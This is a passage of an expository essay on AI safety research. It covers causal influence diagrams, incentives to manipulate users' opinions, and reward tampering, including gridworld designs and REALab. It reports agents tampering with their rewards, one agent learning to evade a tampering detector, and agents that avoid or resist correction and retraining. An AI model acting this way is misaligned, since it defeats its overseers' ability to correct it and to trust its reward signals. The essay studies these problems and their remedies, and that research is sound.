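Carey and colleagues proposed two replacements and illustrated them with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. A *control incentive* requires that the decision can affect the variable and that the variable can affect utility. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance but not on student illness, which affects attendance but isn't affected by the decision. A *response incentive* requires that the variable can affect the decision and that the agent has reason to let it. The lecturer has a response incentive on the number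 of graduate students in the class, because the lecturer knows that number and should take it into account. Illness would also be worth knowing about, but the lecturer has no response incentive on it because nobody can know about it in advance.

### The standard form

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, combined the 2019 and 2020 work into what became the standard version. The new definitions need counterfactuals, so the 2020 paper had introduced the structural causal influence model (SCIM), which consists of:

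- a CID
- an independent random input for every variable
- a function for every variable except the decision, which computes its value from its parents and its random input
- a probability distribution over the random inputs

Once a policy supplies the one missing function, the SCIM is an ordinary causal model, and we can compute counterfactuals as in the alarm example. Everitt and colleagues credit the original idea to Philip Dawid, whose objection to such functions still applies.

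The table defines the framework's four incentive concepts for a variable X and a single decision D. Value of information and value of control are older terms from decision analysis for what the 2019 paper called observation and intervention incentives. The 2020 control incentive became the *instrumental control incentive* (ICI).

| Concept | Meaning | The graph allows it exactly when |
|---|---|---|
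| Value of information | The agent could earn more by observing X before deciding | a path from X to a utility node that D affects is open, given D and the other observations |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to X would change D | the reduced graph has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | The agent could earn more by choosing X's mechanism | the reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node |
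| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, D's influence on X makes a difference to utility | the graph has a directed path from D through X to a utility node |

The test for value of information was already known to be sound, meaning that it never rules out a useful observation. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof that it is also complete, meaning that every observation it leaves in is useful in some model. A 1999 attempt at a proof had shown only that utility may depend on the observation, which doesn't guarantee that seeing it helps.

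A small case of their construction shows how an observation can matter indirectly. Let A and B be independent fair coins with values 1 and −1. The agent sees A and the product A × B, chooses D, and receives utility D × B. If it sets D to A × (A × B), which equals B, it always earns 1. If it sees only one of the two numbers, it learns nothing about B and earns 0 on average. A affects utility only through the decision, but the agent needs it to decode the product. On the graph, A and B both cause the product, like the burglar and the earthquake, so observing the product opens a path between them.

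### When a decision responds

Another example from 2021 shows the difference between value of information and a response incentive. A university trains a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this imaginary population, race affects which high school people attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their grades. Gender affects none of these.

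The model should ignore gender, which is uninformative, and use the high school. Since race affects the high school, changing applicants' race would change the predictions for some of them under every optimal policy, so the model has a response incentive on race. But race has no value of information, because it wouldn't improve the predictions of a model that already uses the school.

Everitt and colleagues connect response incentives to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's race or gender had been different. They prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. In the example, hiding the high school from the model removes this incentive. But race then gains value of information, so the model will use race if it ever gets access to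 it another way.

Response incentives can also be desirable. Designers want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button, for example.

### The instrumental control incentive

Value of control still includes wishes. To isolate the agent's actual influence, the 2021 paper uses a nested counterfactual. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the decision were d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took that value while the decision itself, and all its other effects, stayed as they were. Given what the agent has observed, pa, it has an ICI on X if for every optimal policy there is some decision d with

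E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

Everitt, Fox and colleagues give an intuitive reading of the instrumental control incentive (ICI) in an overview for the Causal Incentives Working Group, the research group that grew up around this work. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change utility, there is an ICI on X.

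One half of the graphical criterion has a short proof. Suppose no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. Then either no directed path runs from D to X, or none runs from X to a utility node, because two such paths would join into a path through X.

If D has no path to X, changing the decision can't change X. X_d then equals X for every setting of the random inputs, so setting X to X_d leaves utility unchanged. If X has no path to a utility node, setting X to any value, including X_d, leaves utility unchanged. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U for every setting of the random inputs, so the two expectations are equal for every policy and every observation, and there is no ICI.

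This makes the criterion useful for safety. If a designer can draw a correct diagram without such a path, there is no ICI on X, whatever the functions and probabilities are.

The completeness proof starts instead with any graph that does have the path. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the optimal decision is 1. Had X taken the value it would have under decision 0, utility would have been 0, so there is an ICI on X. No graphical test can therefore rule out more variables and still always be right. Ruling out an ICI on a variable that lies on such a path requires some knowledge of the functions or the probabilities.

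### A recommender that changes its users

The main example in the 2021 paper is a system that chooses posts to maximize clicks. Each post affects whether the user clicks now and what they think afterwards, and their changed opinions affect how much they click. The diagram has a path from posts through opinions to clicks, so there may be an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinions.

With invented numbers, suppose that

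clicks = 2 + 3 × opinion shift + appeal

A calm post has an opinion shift of 0 and an appeal of 0. A heated post has an opinion shift of 1 and an appeal of −1, because the user likes it less. The calm post gets 2 clicks and the heated one gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, so the system shows the heated post.

We check for an ICI by keeping the heated post but giving the user the opinions they would have had after the calm one. The shift is now 0 and the appeal is still −1, so the result is 1 click instead of 4. This difference means there is an ICI on opinion, and the heated post gets more clicks than the calm one only because it changes the user's opinions.

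Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The heated post would then earn 2 − 1 = 1 and the calm post 2, so the system would show the calm one. No arrow runs from the changed opinions to the new reward, so the graph rules out an ICI on them. The system still has an ICI on predicted clicks, so it keeps looking for posts that the user will like.

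This depends on the quality of the prediction. If the model learns from people who have already read heated posts, its predictions will include the effect the designers wanted to leave out. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post gets when people see it by itself.

The recommender has much the same incentive as Demski and Garrabrant's agent that changes people to make them easier to satisfy. The redesign removes that incentive by judging posts against the opinions people had beforehand. But it requires the designers to already know which variable is the user's opinion and to be able to measure it before the system acts. Demski and Garrabrant's question about stable pointers to value was partly about how an agent could identify things like a user's opinion at all.

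### What an ICI does not imply

The inequality sign in the definition means only that the two values differ, so an ICI can exist even when the system's influence reduces its clicks. Suppose the diagram gave appeal its own node. If the user saw the heated post but found it as appealing as the calm one, the system would get 5 clicks instead of 4. The system therefore has an ICI on appeal too, even though its effect on appeal loses it a click.

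An ICI can exist even when the best policy leaves the variable unchanged. If the heated post's appeal were −4, it would get only 1 click and the system would choose the calm post. But the calm post would get 5 clicks if it were combined with the opinions that the heated post produces, so there would still be an ICI on opinion.

Everitt and colleagues mention a related test by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which checks whether the agent would act differently if its decision couldn't influence the variable. In the original example, the system would switch to the calm post if it couldn't change opinions, but would still choose the heated post if it couldn't change appeal. This test is closer to what people mean by manipulating someone on purpose. But both tests give the same condition on the graph, so a diagram can't distinguish them.

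The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is. If the 3 in the click formula were 0.001, the diagram would look the same and the ICI on opinion would remain, but the system would choose the calm post. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their method can overestimate incentives, since a path shows only that one is possible. By analogy with a 1995 result about d-separation, they expected almost all probability distributions to produce an incentive wherever the graph permits one. False alarms would then be rare in a mathematical sense, but the diagram still wouldn't distinguish a negligible incentive from a dangerous one.

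The method also needs the right graph, and data about decisions and their outcomes may not be enough to find it. Suppose a post completely determines the user's mood, and the mood determines the clicks. A diagram with arrows from the post to both mood and clicks, and none between those two, would fit the same data under every policy but wrongly show no ICI on mood. Everitt and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to explain why they need stronger causal assumptions than earlier work on influence diagrams. They say designers often know the relevant arrows because they chose the agent's objective and set-up. Later work by the group tries to derive the diagram from experiments.

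A CID also has a fixed set of arrows, but in many situations an early event determines which causes operate later, as when a robot breaks a sensor or someone connects a program to the internet. Decision trees and game trees can represent this, though less compactly. The limitation matters particularly for embedded agents like Emmy, who can alter herself and her surroundings and so may create or destroy connections that are fixed in the diagram.

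Finally, the definitions concern optimal policies, which a trained system need not follow, and they assume causal decision theory.

### Several decisions

The four criteria apply to a single decision, but a reinforcement learning agent makes many. One workaround is to treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. Everitt and colleagues note that it is then no longer possible to tell which action an incentive belongs to. Another is to study one decision at a time and hold the policies for the others fixed, though in practice those policies might adapt.

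van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, dealt with several decisions directly. A diagram is soluble if the agent can work out the best rule for each decision, in some order, without knowing which rules it used for earlier ones. This is always so when the agent remembers all its past observations and decisions, and sometimes when it doesn't.

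The test for these diagrams dates from 2000. It removes useless information links one at a time, because removing one link can make another useless. The order of removal does not affect the final graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that every remaining observation of a chance variable is useful in some model. The proof is harder than the one for a single decision because the paths that carry information may pass through other decisions, and nobody can simply assign a function to a decision.

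The result doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own earlier decisions. Suppose a decision D and a later decision D′ both affect utility, and the agent sees D when it chooses D′. The graphical test classifies this memory as potentially useful. But the agent can settle in advance on one best value for D, so it learns nothing by remembering D.

The problem is still partly open for agents that forget important things. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) showed in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* that some of the known conditions for dismissing an observation are necessary, but did not settle the others. Agents that forget are closer to Emmy, who can't remember everything she has seen.

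### Several agents

With more than one agent, even the definitions become doubtful. Value of information compares a world in which the agent sees X with one in which it doesn't, holding everything else fixed. But an opponent who knows that the agent has more information may play more cautiously, which can leave the agent worse off. Everitt and colleagues accept that other agents' policies would often change, so the single-agent criteria can give wrong answers.

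One example comes from reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's objective is a high score, and the critic's is to predict the real reward. The state of the world lies on no path from the action to the actor's score, so by the single-agent test the actor has no ICI on the state. But the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states. The actor therefore behaves as if it had an incentive to control the state, so finding no ICI in a diagram of the actor alone would be misleading.

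Structural causal games later extended SCIMs to several agents. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) proposes a model in which the equations are the players' best responses to one another. After an intervention, one solves the whole system again, so the players' policies adapt. The equations can form loops, which CIDs forbid.

### New uses and departures in 2026

The 2021 framework leaves the modeller to decide what the utility in a CID depends on. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a rule for this decision. Once we know a variable's direct effects, the value we attach to it should not depend on anything else, except possibly its own causes and history. For example, whether you have a headache affects how much you value a headache pill only because you think the pill cures headaches. Vassend uses the rule to derive an algorithm that builds an influence diagram from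 a causal graph. The graph must include every shared effect of its variables. If a medicine and orange juice have a side effect when taken together and the graph omits it, the algorithm will wrongly treat their values as independent.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends SCIMs for use in economics. Its models can limit which decisions are available, as when a consumer can't spend more than they have. They can also leave some inputs unspecified, so modellers can join several models. In a version that repeats over time, the model includes how the agent forms memories. The agent doesn't have to form its beliefs rationally, and it can weigh the drawbacks of remembering against the benefits. This brings the framework a little closer to embedded agency, since the agent's limits become part of the situation it faces. But the modeller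 still has to specify those limits from outside, and the paper covers only a single agent.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, objects that this kind of analysis only describes the incentives a system already has. Su wants to build incentives into personal AI agents by making resources such as computing time, memory and permissions depend on the agents' verified past performance. This works only if those resources affect the agent's decisions, much like the easy half of the ICI criterion, under which a variable can't matter unless it is connected to the decision and the utility.

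In an experiment with two language models, 60 tasks and 240 runs, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated resources while the agent was running raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This is good evidence that resources help, but not that the models tried harder to earn them. Su studied the scheme's long-term behavior only in simulation.

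The counterfactual oracle stops a system from changing the world to fit its answers, but its operators must eventually learn the truth. Answering questions that people can't check is a harder problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Everitt, 2026) uses CIDs to study how to train a system to report honestly what it believes in such cases.

In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a system answers questions about the weather from a report that lists temperature, rainfall and wind. Somebody asks whether the sun was shining, which the report omits and the developers never observed. The diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the training reward, because the developers can't base a reward on something they don't know. The researchers use one causal model for the real environment and another for what the system believes about it. An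 answer is truthful if it is correct in the real environment, and honest if it is the most probable answer given the system's beliefs. The two coincide for a capable enough system with enough information, so rewarding correct answers would also reward honest ones, but the developers can't do this for the question about sunshine.

But the same rewards also fit another goal. Suppose a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer labels the training examples without mistakes. The system might learn to identify correct code, or to predict what the engineer would think. The two rules give the same answers throughout training but differ later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

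Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes outside the training data, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may produce one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn to predict them, every fully capable system will be dishonest. They assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A system with very different concepts might have no clear honest answer to give.

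This result extends the causal work to what Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment. Like their argument about testing programs from outside, it does not rule out looking inside the system. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting some of the feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings.

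## 2019 to 2021: reward tampering and the agent designs that avoid it

A recommender rewarded for clicks can gain by changing its users' opinions. A more capable system might gain more by changing the program that counts the clicks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The paper, which first appeared in 2019, uses causal influence diagrams to work out which kinds of agent would have a reason to tamper. It also covers several remedies that other researchers had proposed and states what each one assumes.

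Engineers usually give an agent a task by writing or training a reward function and connecting it to sensors, and they often keep a way to update it. Everitt and colleagues call this arrangement the reward process. Tampering means inappropriately influencing that process. An agent can also exploit a badly chosen reward without tampering, as the boat that circled in a lagoon did.

An agent can tamper with its reward in two ways, which need different remedies. It tampers with the *reward function* when it changes the program that computes the reward, or interferes with the feedback that people use to train or correct that program. For example, it might write its own software update and install a reward function that always returns the maximum. It tampers with the function's *inputs* when it gives the program false information. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS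 receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. The delusion box is an extreme case of input tampering.

For each design, the paper examines whether tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning that the agent can tamper and would get more reward by doing so. An instrumental goal is narrower than an instrumental control incentive, which requires only that the agent's influence affects its reward, but the same graphical test can rule out both.

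### A reward function that the agent can walk on

The running example is a small grid of tiles on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. Two of the tiles hold the parameters of the reward function, and at time t the agent observes the reward

Rₜ = Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and its sign flips when the agent steps on its tile. At the start, both have the wrong sign, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both parameters. The user assumes the agent will neither avoid the user's tile nor step on the parameter tiles.

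In the general model, Θₜ is the implemented reward function at time t and Θ* is the intended one. The agent observes R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world, but the user cares about R(Sₜ; Θ*). The diagram has two routes from the first action to the next reward. The route A₁ → S₂ → R₂ represents moving rocks and diamonds, and A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ represents tampering.

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes the reward it observes, so it will use both routes. Its best plan is to set both parameters to +1 and collect rocks as well as diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

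An ordinary Markov decision process can't represent stepping on the two parameter tiles as cheating, because they are tiles like any others and stepping on them is a legal move. The word "tampering" has no meaning until someone decides which part of the environment counts as the reward function and what the user was assuming about it.

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, may have been the first to run into this problem, when he designed programs that could rewrite all of their own code. In 2007 he proposed that such a program should evaluate possible futures with the reward function it has now. Dewey's observation-utility maximizers work in the same way. Everitt and colleagues call the principle current-reward-function optimization. At time k, the agent's objective changes from

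Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where both sums run over the future times t. The agent at time k can't influence Θₖ, which is already in place when it acts. It might do better if its current reward function were more generous, but no path leads from its action to that function.

The route A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ is now gone, but the agent may have a different objective at each step. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out to make room for diamonds. So what it should do now depends on what it assumes about its own later behaviour.

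If the agent takes future changes to its reward function into account, the longer path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ remains. A different reward function at time 2 wouldn't change how the agent at time 1 scores the outcome, but it would change the outcome by changing what the agent does at time 2. The safest way to keep the later agent pursuing the current goal is to preserve the reward function. In the gridworld, this agent stays off the parameter tiles, detours around the user, and collects rocks. It is the "realistic" agent of 2016 under a new name. It doesn't rewrite its reward function, but it still tampers with its feedback by avoiding the user.

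Alternatively, the agent can ignore future changes to its reward function and plan as if it will choose all its later actions by the current one. In the diagram of this objective, no path leads from Θ₂ to any reward, so the agent has no reason to change the function or to protect it. In the gridworld, the agent sets off to collect rocks. The user is in its way, so it walks over them, receives the correction and collects diamonds instead.

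The good outcome depends partly on the user's position, because an agent with no reason to avoid corrections has no reason to seek them out either. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Engineers may also make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the behaviour it actually follows, may naturally take changes into account, while Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best available behaviour, may naturally ignore them.

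In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment with learning agents. They borrowed an idea from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where words on the ground state the rules and the player can push the words around. The reward function at first correctly rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. The other agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could collect, maximized whichever one the words currently rewarded, and didn't tamper. The standard agent received more observed reward but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

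### Learning what the user intended

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. If it could anticipate them without trying to steer them, it might avoid actions it would later regret. Everitt and colleagues treat the reward function as the output of a learning process, and require that the expected output be the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong calls such a process uninfluenceable.

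Suppose an agent thinks its user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. In this invented example, it can get a reward of 2 if the answer is rocks, which are easy to push, and 1 if the answer is diamonds. If it simply asks, its expected reward is 1.5. But if it can persuade the user to say "rocks" 80% of the time, and its learning rule takes the answer at face value, its expected reward is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it will persuade the user. With an uninfluenceable learning process, the odds would stay even on average whatever the agent said, and it would gain nothing by persuasion.

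One way to build such a process is *direct learning*. The agent tries to maximize the intended reward R(Sₜ; Θ*), which it never sees, and treats what the user does and says as evidence about Θ*. It can't change what the user intended all along, but it can influence the evidence through the path A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where D₂ is the data the user provides. Every path from the data to a reward runs through one of the agent's later actions, so the data can affect the reward only by informing those actions. The agent's only reason to influence the data is therefore to make it more informative. In the gridworld, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that the user wants diamonds, and collects them.

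This can still go wrong, because forcibly interrogating the user might be informative too. Direct learning also depends heavily on the agent's assumptions about how the data relate to the user's intentions. The agent can't learn this relationship from experience, since it never observes the true reward, so the designer has to specify it. A common assumption is that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, but that doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with. If the assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a good correction as uninformative.

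The other way is a *counterfactual reward function*. The agent estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and optimizes that function in the real world. The diagram contains two copies of most variables, one actual and one hypothetical, and no path leads from the agent's real actions to the hypothetical reward function. The actual reward function is still evidence about the hypothetical one, so the agent may have a reason to make it more informative. In the gridworld, the harmless policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

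If how the user makes corrections is stable, the agent can learn it from data, and the designer doesn't have to specify it. But the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy, for instance because it responds to something that happened only because of the agent's real behaviour.

| Design | Path from action to reward through the reward function or the user's data | Best plan in the gridworld |
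|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | action → reward function → reward | set both parameters to +1, collect rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, taking changes into account | action → later reward function → later action → state → reward | avoid the user and the parameters, collect rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | none | walk over the user, leave the parameters alone, collect diamonds |
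| Direct learning | action → user's data → later action → state → reward (information only) | go to the user at once, collect diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | action → actual reward function → later action → state → reward (information only) | predict the user's correction, collect diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs in the last three rows. An agent could learn in an uninfluenceable way while ignoring possible changes to its learning process. If the learning started to cause problems, the user could replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to resist.

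### Armstrong's version of the same idea

Armstrong and three co-authors, including Orseau, introduced the term "uninfluenceable" in 2020, using their own formalism. The designer supplies a rule ρ that takes the complete history of an agent's actions and observations and returns the probability that each possible reward function is the right one. The formalism needs no separate variable for what the user intended.

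Everitt and colleagues split each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data, which informs the agent about the reward function. They also add the intended reward function Θ* as a node. From the agent's point of view, this is mostly a change of notation, since Θ* is one more unknown fact about its environment. When the learning process is uninfluenceable, an environment with an intended reward function can be translated into an environment with a rule that assigns reward functions to environments, and vice versa.

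Armstrong's rule ρ is better suited to describing bad learning processes, because it can represent one that the agent can push towards an easy reward function, as in the rocks example. Direct learning excludes such processes by definition. The causal version, however, shows which arrows create the incentive. It also assumes that there is a fact about what the user intended and that the agent's model contains a variable for it. These assumptions supply much of what Demski and Garrabrant were looking for when they asked for a stable pointer to value.

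### Fooling a reward function that nobody has changed

None of this protects the reward function's inputs. In a second gridworld, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function takes the same four tiles as input. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area.

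In the diagram, the path is A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, where O₂ is the observation and Θᴼ₂ describes how observations relate to the things that matter for the task. Some changes to this relationship are harmless, such as when an agent turns its head and sees something different. Input tampering means pushing the relationship outside the range the designer intended. This is harder to define precisely than a change to a program, because we can run a reward function on test inputs but can't show a camera alternative worlds.

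If the agent and the reward function share a camera, blinding it also deprives the agent of a view it may need for planning. Ring and Orseau had noticed this with the delusion box. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can blind that camera without losing its own view.

Everitt and colleagues first consider a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then there is a reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, takes one step to the right, and stops. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but anyone able to write it could program the policy directly. A useful one would have to detect when the task is done and leave the agent to work out how to do it. History-based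 rewards can't prevent tampering with the reward function, because the original function can't penalise the agent after the agent has replaced it.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed the more practical idea of making the reward depend on what the agent believes. An agent that plans with a model of the world keeps a summary of what it has learned and uses it to predict what it will see next. Hibbard's reward function scores this summary instead of the latest observation. An agent that has just taped four pictures of diamonds to its lens has no reason to believe there are diamonds behind them. In the gridworld, observations start out clean, and the agent can clean them again by adding a fifth fake, which removes them all. A model trained to predict future observations will therefore do better if it keeps track of the real diamonds.

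The reward function now takes the agent's beliefs as input, and the format of those beliefs can change. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. The designer must again choose whether the agent takes such changes into account. An agent that does may try to preserve its predictive model and may resist retraining, while one that ignores them has no reason to influence the model.

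Even then, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The observations must also reveal progress on the task at least some of the time, because beliefs can't contain more information than the history they are based on.

Belief-based rewards can be combined with current-reward-function optimization. If the paper's assumptions hold, neither kind of tampering is an instrumental goal for an agent that uses both and ignores future changes to its reward function and predictive model.

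### The assumptions and the embedded agent

Three of these assumptions concern the reward function, and each corresponds to a missing arrow in the diagram. The reward function must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must be *uninformative*, meaning it gives the agent no information about how the world will develop. It must also be *state-based*, meaning it scores the state of the world and not the reward function in place at the time. The agent that takes changes into account needs all three assumptions to guarantee that it will only want to preserve its reward function. The agent that ignores changes doesn't need the uninformative assumption.

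Everitt and colleagues describe two cases in which an agent may still tamper with its reward function. If other agents can read the function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a modified function would give the agent useful information, the agent may modify the function just to see the reaction.

Emmy, the embedded agent, would violate the first assumption. Her goals are stored in the same physical material as everything else, so someone who can inspect that material can react to them, like the interviewer who reads a job applicant's source code. The second assumption would probably fail too, because corrections have causes. A user who suddenly stops asking for rocks may know something about rocks that Emmy doesn't.

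The third assumption requires a line between the reward function and the state, so it is less of a free design choice than it looks. Everitt and colleagues allow the state to be the physical state of the entire universe. For an embedded agent, that state would include the memory chip that holds the reward function, so the diagram could no longer show the reward function and the state as separate nodes.

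The paper also assumes that time comes in steps, that the agent has well-defined channels for actions and observations, and that it can freely choose its actions. Discrete time is a minor limitation, because the modeller can make the steps as short as needed. The channels are a bigger problem, because Emmy, the embedded agent, doesn't have them, though Alexei does.

The design that performs best in the gridworld has a further difficulty. It plans as if its current goal will guide all its future actions, which an agent with an accurate model of itself would know to be false. The designer can train an agent on a hypothetical objective without contradiction, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this may restrict how the designer can train it.

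The paper classifies reward tampering as a problem of embedded agency. The causal analysis makes progress on it for a designer who has already separated the agent, its reward function and the world.

### Rewards made of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that the DeepMind researchers built for embedded agency research, in which tampering is physically possible. In an ordinary simulator, nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that carries the reward to the agent. In REALab, the reward is the distance between two blocks on the floor of a three-dimensional room. The supervisor sets the reward by moving one block, and the agent then reads it. If the agent pushes that block, it corrupts one reading. If it pushes the other block, it also shifts every later reading, because the supervisor still measures from that block's original position.

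Much of REALab's design came from Botworld, a simulated world that Soares and Fallenstein published in 2014. Everything in Botworld, including the agents, is made of the same few parts, so there is no sharp boundary between an agent and its surroundings. But Kumar and colleagues call REALab only partially embedded, because its agents can't alter their own code or the activity inside their networks.

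The main task in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) was to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. The standard agents trained on it ignored the apples and tampered instead, going straight to the blocks and carrying them off. The researchers then trained a detector that caught every tampering episode of one standard agent, and used it to penalize a new agent. The new agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

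Their own remedy has two parts. The first is to replace rewards with approval, a score for how good an action is in the long run. The agent then only has to choose the best-scoring action at each step, so it gains nothing by planning ahead to tamper. Agents trained this way mostly collected apples, but still grabbed a block when they passed one. The second part, decoupling, deals with those cases. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one, and asks the supervisor to score the other.

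With invented numbers, suppose that the supervisor scores working at 1 and moving a block at 0, but that moving a block adds 10 to the next reading. Without decoupling, the agent reads 1 after working and 10 after moving a block, so it learns to move blocks. With decoupling, it chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about separately, picking each option half the time. Whichever action it asks about, it moves a block half the time, which adds an average of 5 to the reading. The readings therefore average 6 for working and 5 for moving a block, so the agent learns to work.

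The general proof is nearly as short. Let δ(k) be the true approval for the action k that the agent asks about, and c the corruption. The expected change to the policy is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

where ∇log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The corruption separates out because it doesn't depend on k, and the last factor is always zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. What remains is the change that uncorrupted feedback would have produced.

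| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental bumps. Decoupled policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, matched that rate. But the approval came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, not from a person. The proof also requires that tampering raise the score of every action by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. For example, an assistant might persuade its user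 that persuasion is good, which would raise the score of only that action.

The experiments also revealed a problem for any analysis that starts from an agent's objective. The decoupled version of Q-learning includes a statistical correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without the correction, the agent received the same kind of feedback but tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%, and in a simple theoretical example it settled on tampering. Uesato and colleagues concluded that one can't always tell from the feedback a learning algorithm receives which function it optimizes, if any.

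### Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

Turner (2022) took this doubt much further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that we should not expect reinforcement learning to usually produce a system that pursues reward. Reward changes a network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. Nothing in this process requires the network to represent reward, let alone value it.

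Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins at those moments, so the button strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. If the robot later comes to understand the button, it could predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and make it stop collecting trash. A robot that cares about trash would therefore leave the button alone. Turner adds that evolution selected people for having many descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible.

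Certain algorithms have been proven to converge on a policy that maximizes reward, provided the agent keeps trying everything. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would inevitably end up taking the most rewarding drug, even if it were on the far side of the world. Real agents don't explore this way, and one that did would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its reward signal, but denies that real training leads toward AIXI. In 2023 Turner clarified that the essay was about policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world.

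The usual reply is that optimal behaviour is the limit that training approaches. A system that understands its situation and picks whatever it expects to score best will do at least as well in training as one that follows an aim that only correlates with the score, so more training should favour it. In any case, Everitt and colleagues claimed only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper, and that such goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them.

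I think both sides have missed how far the objection reaches.

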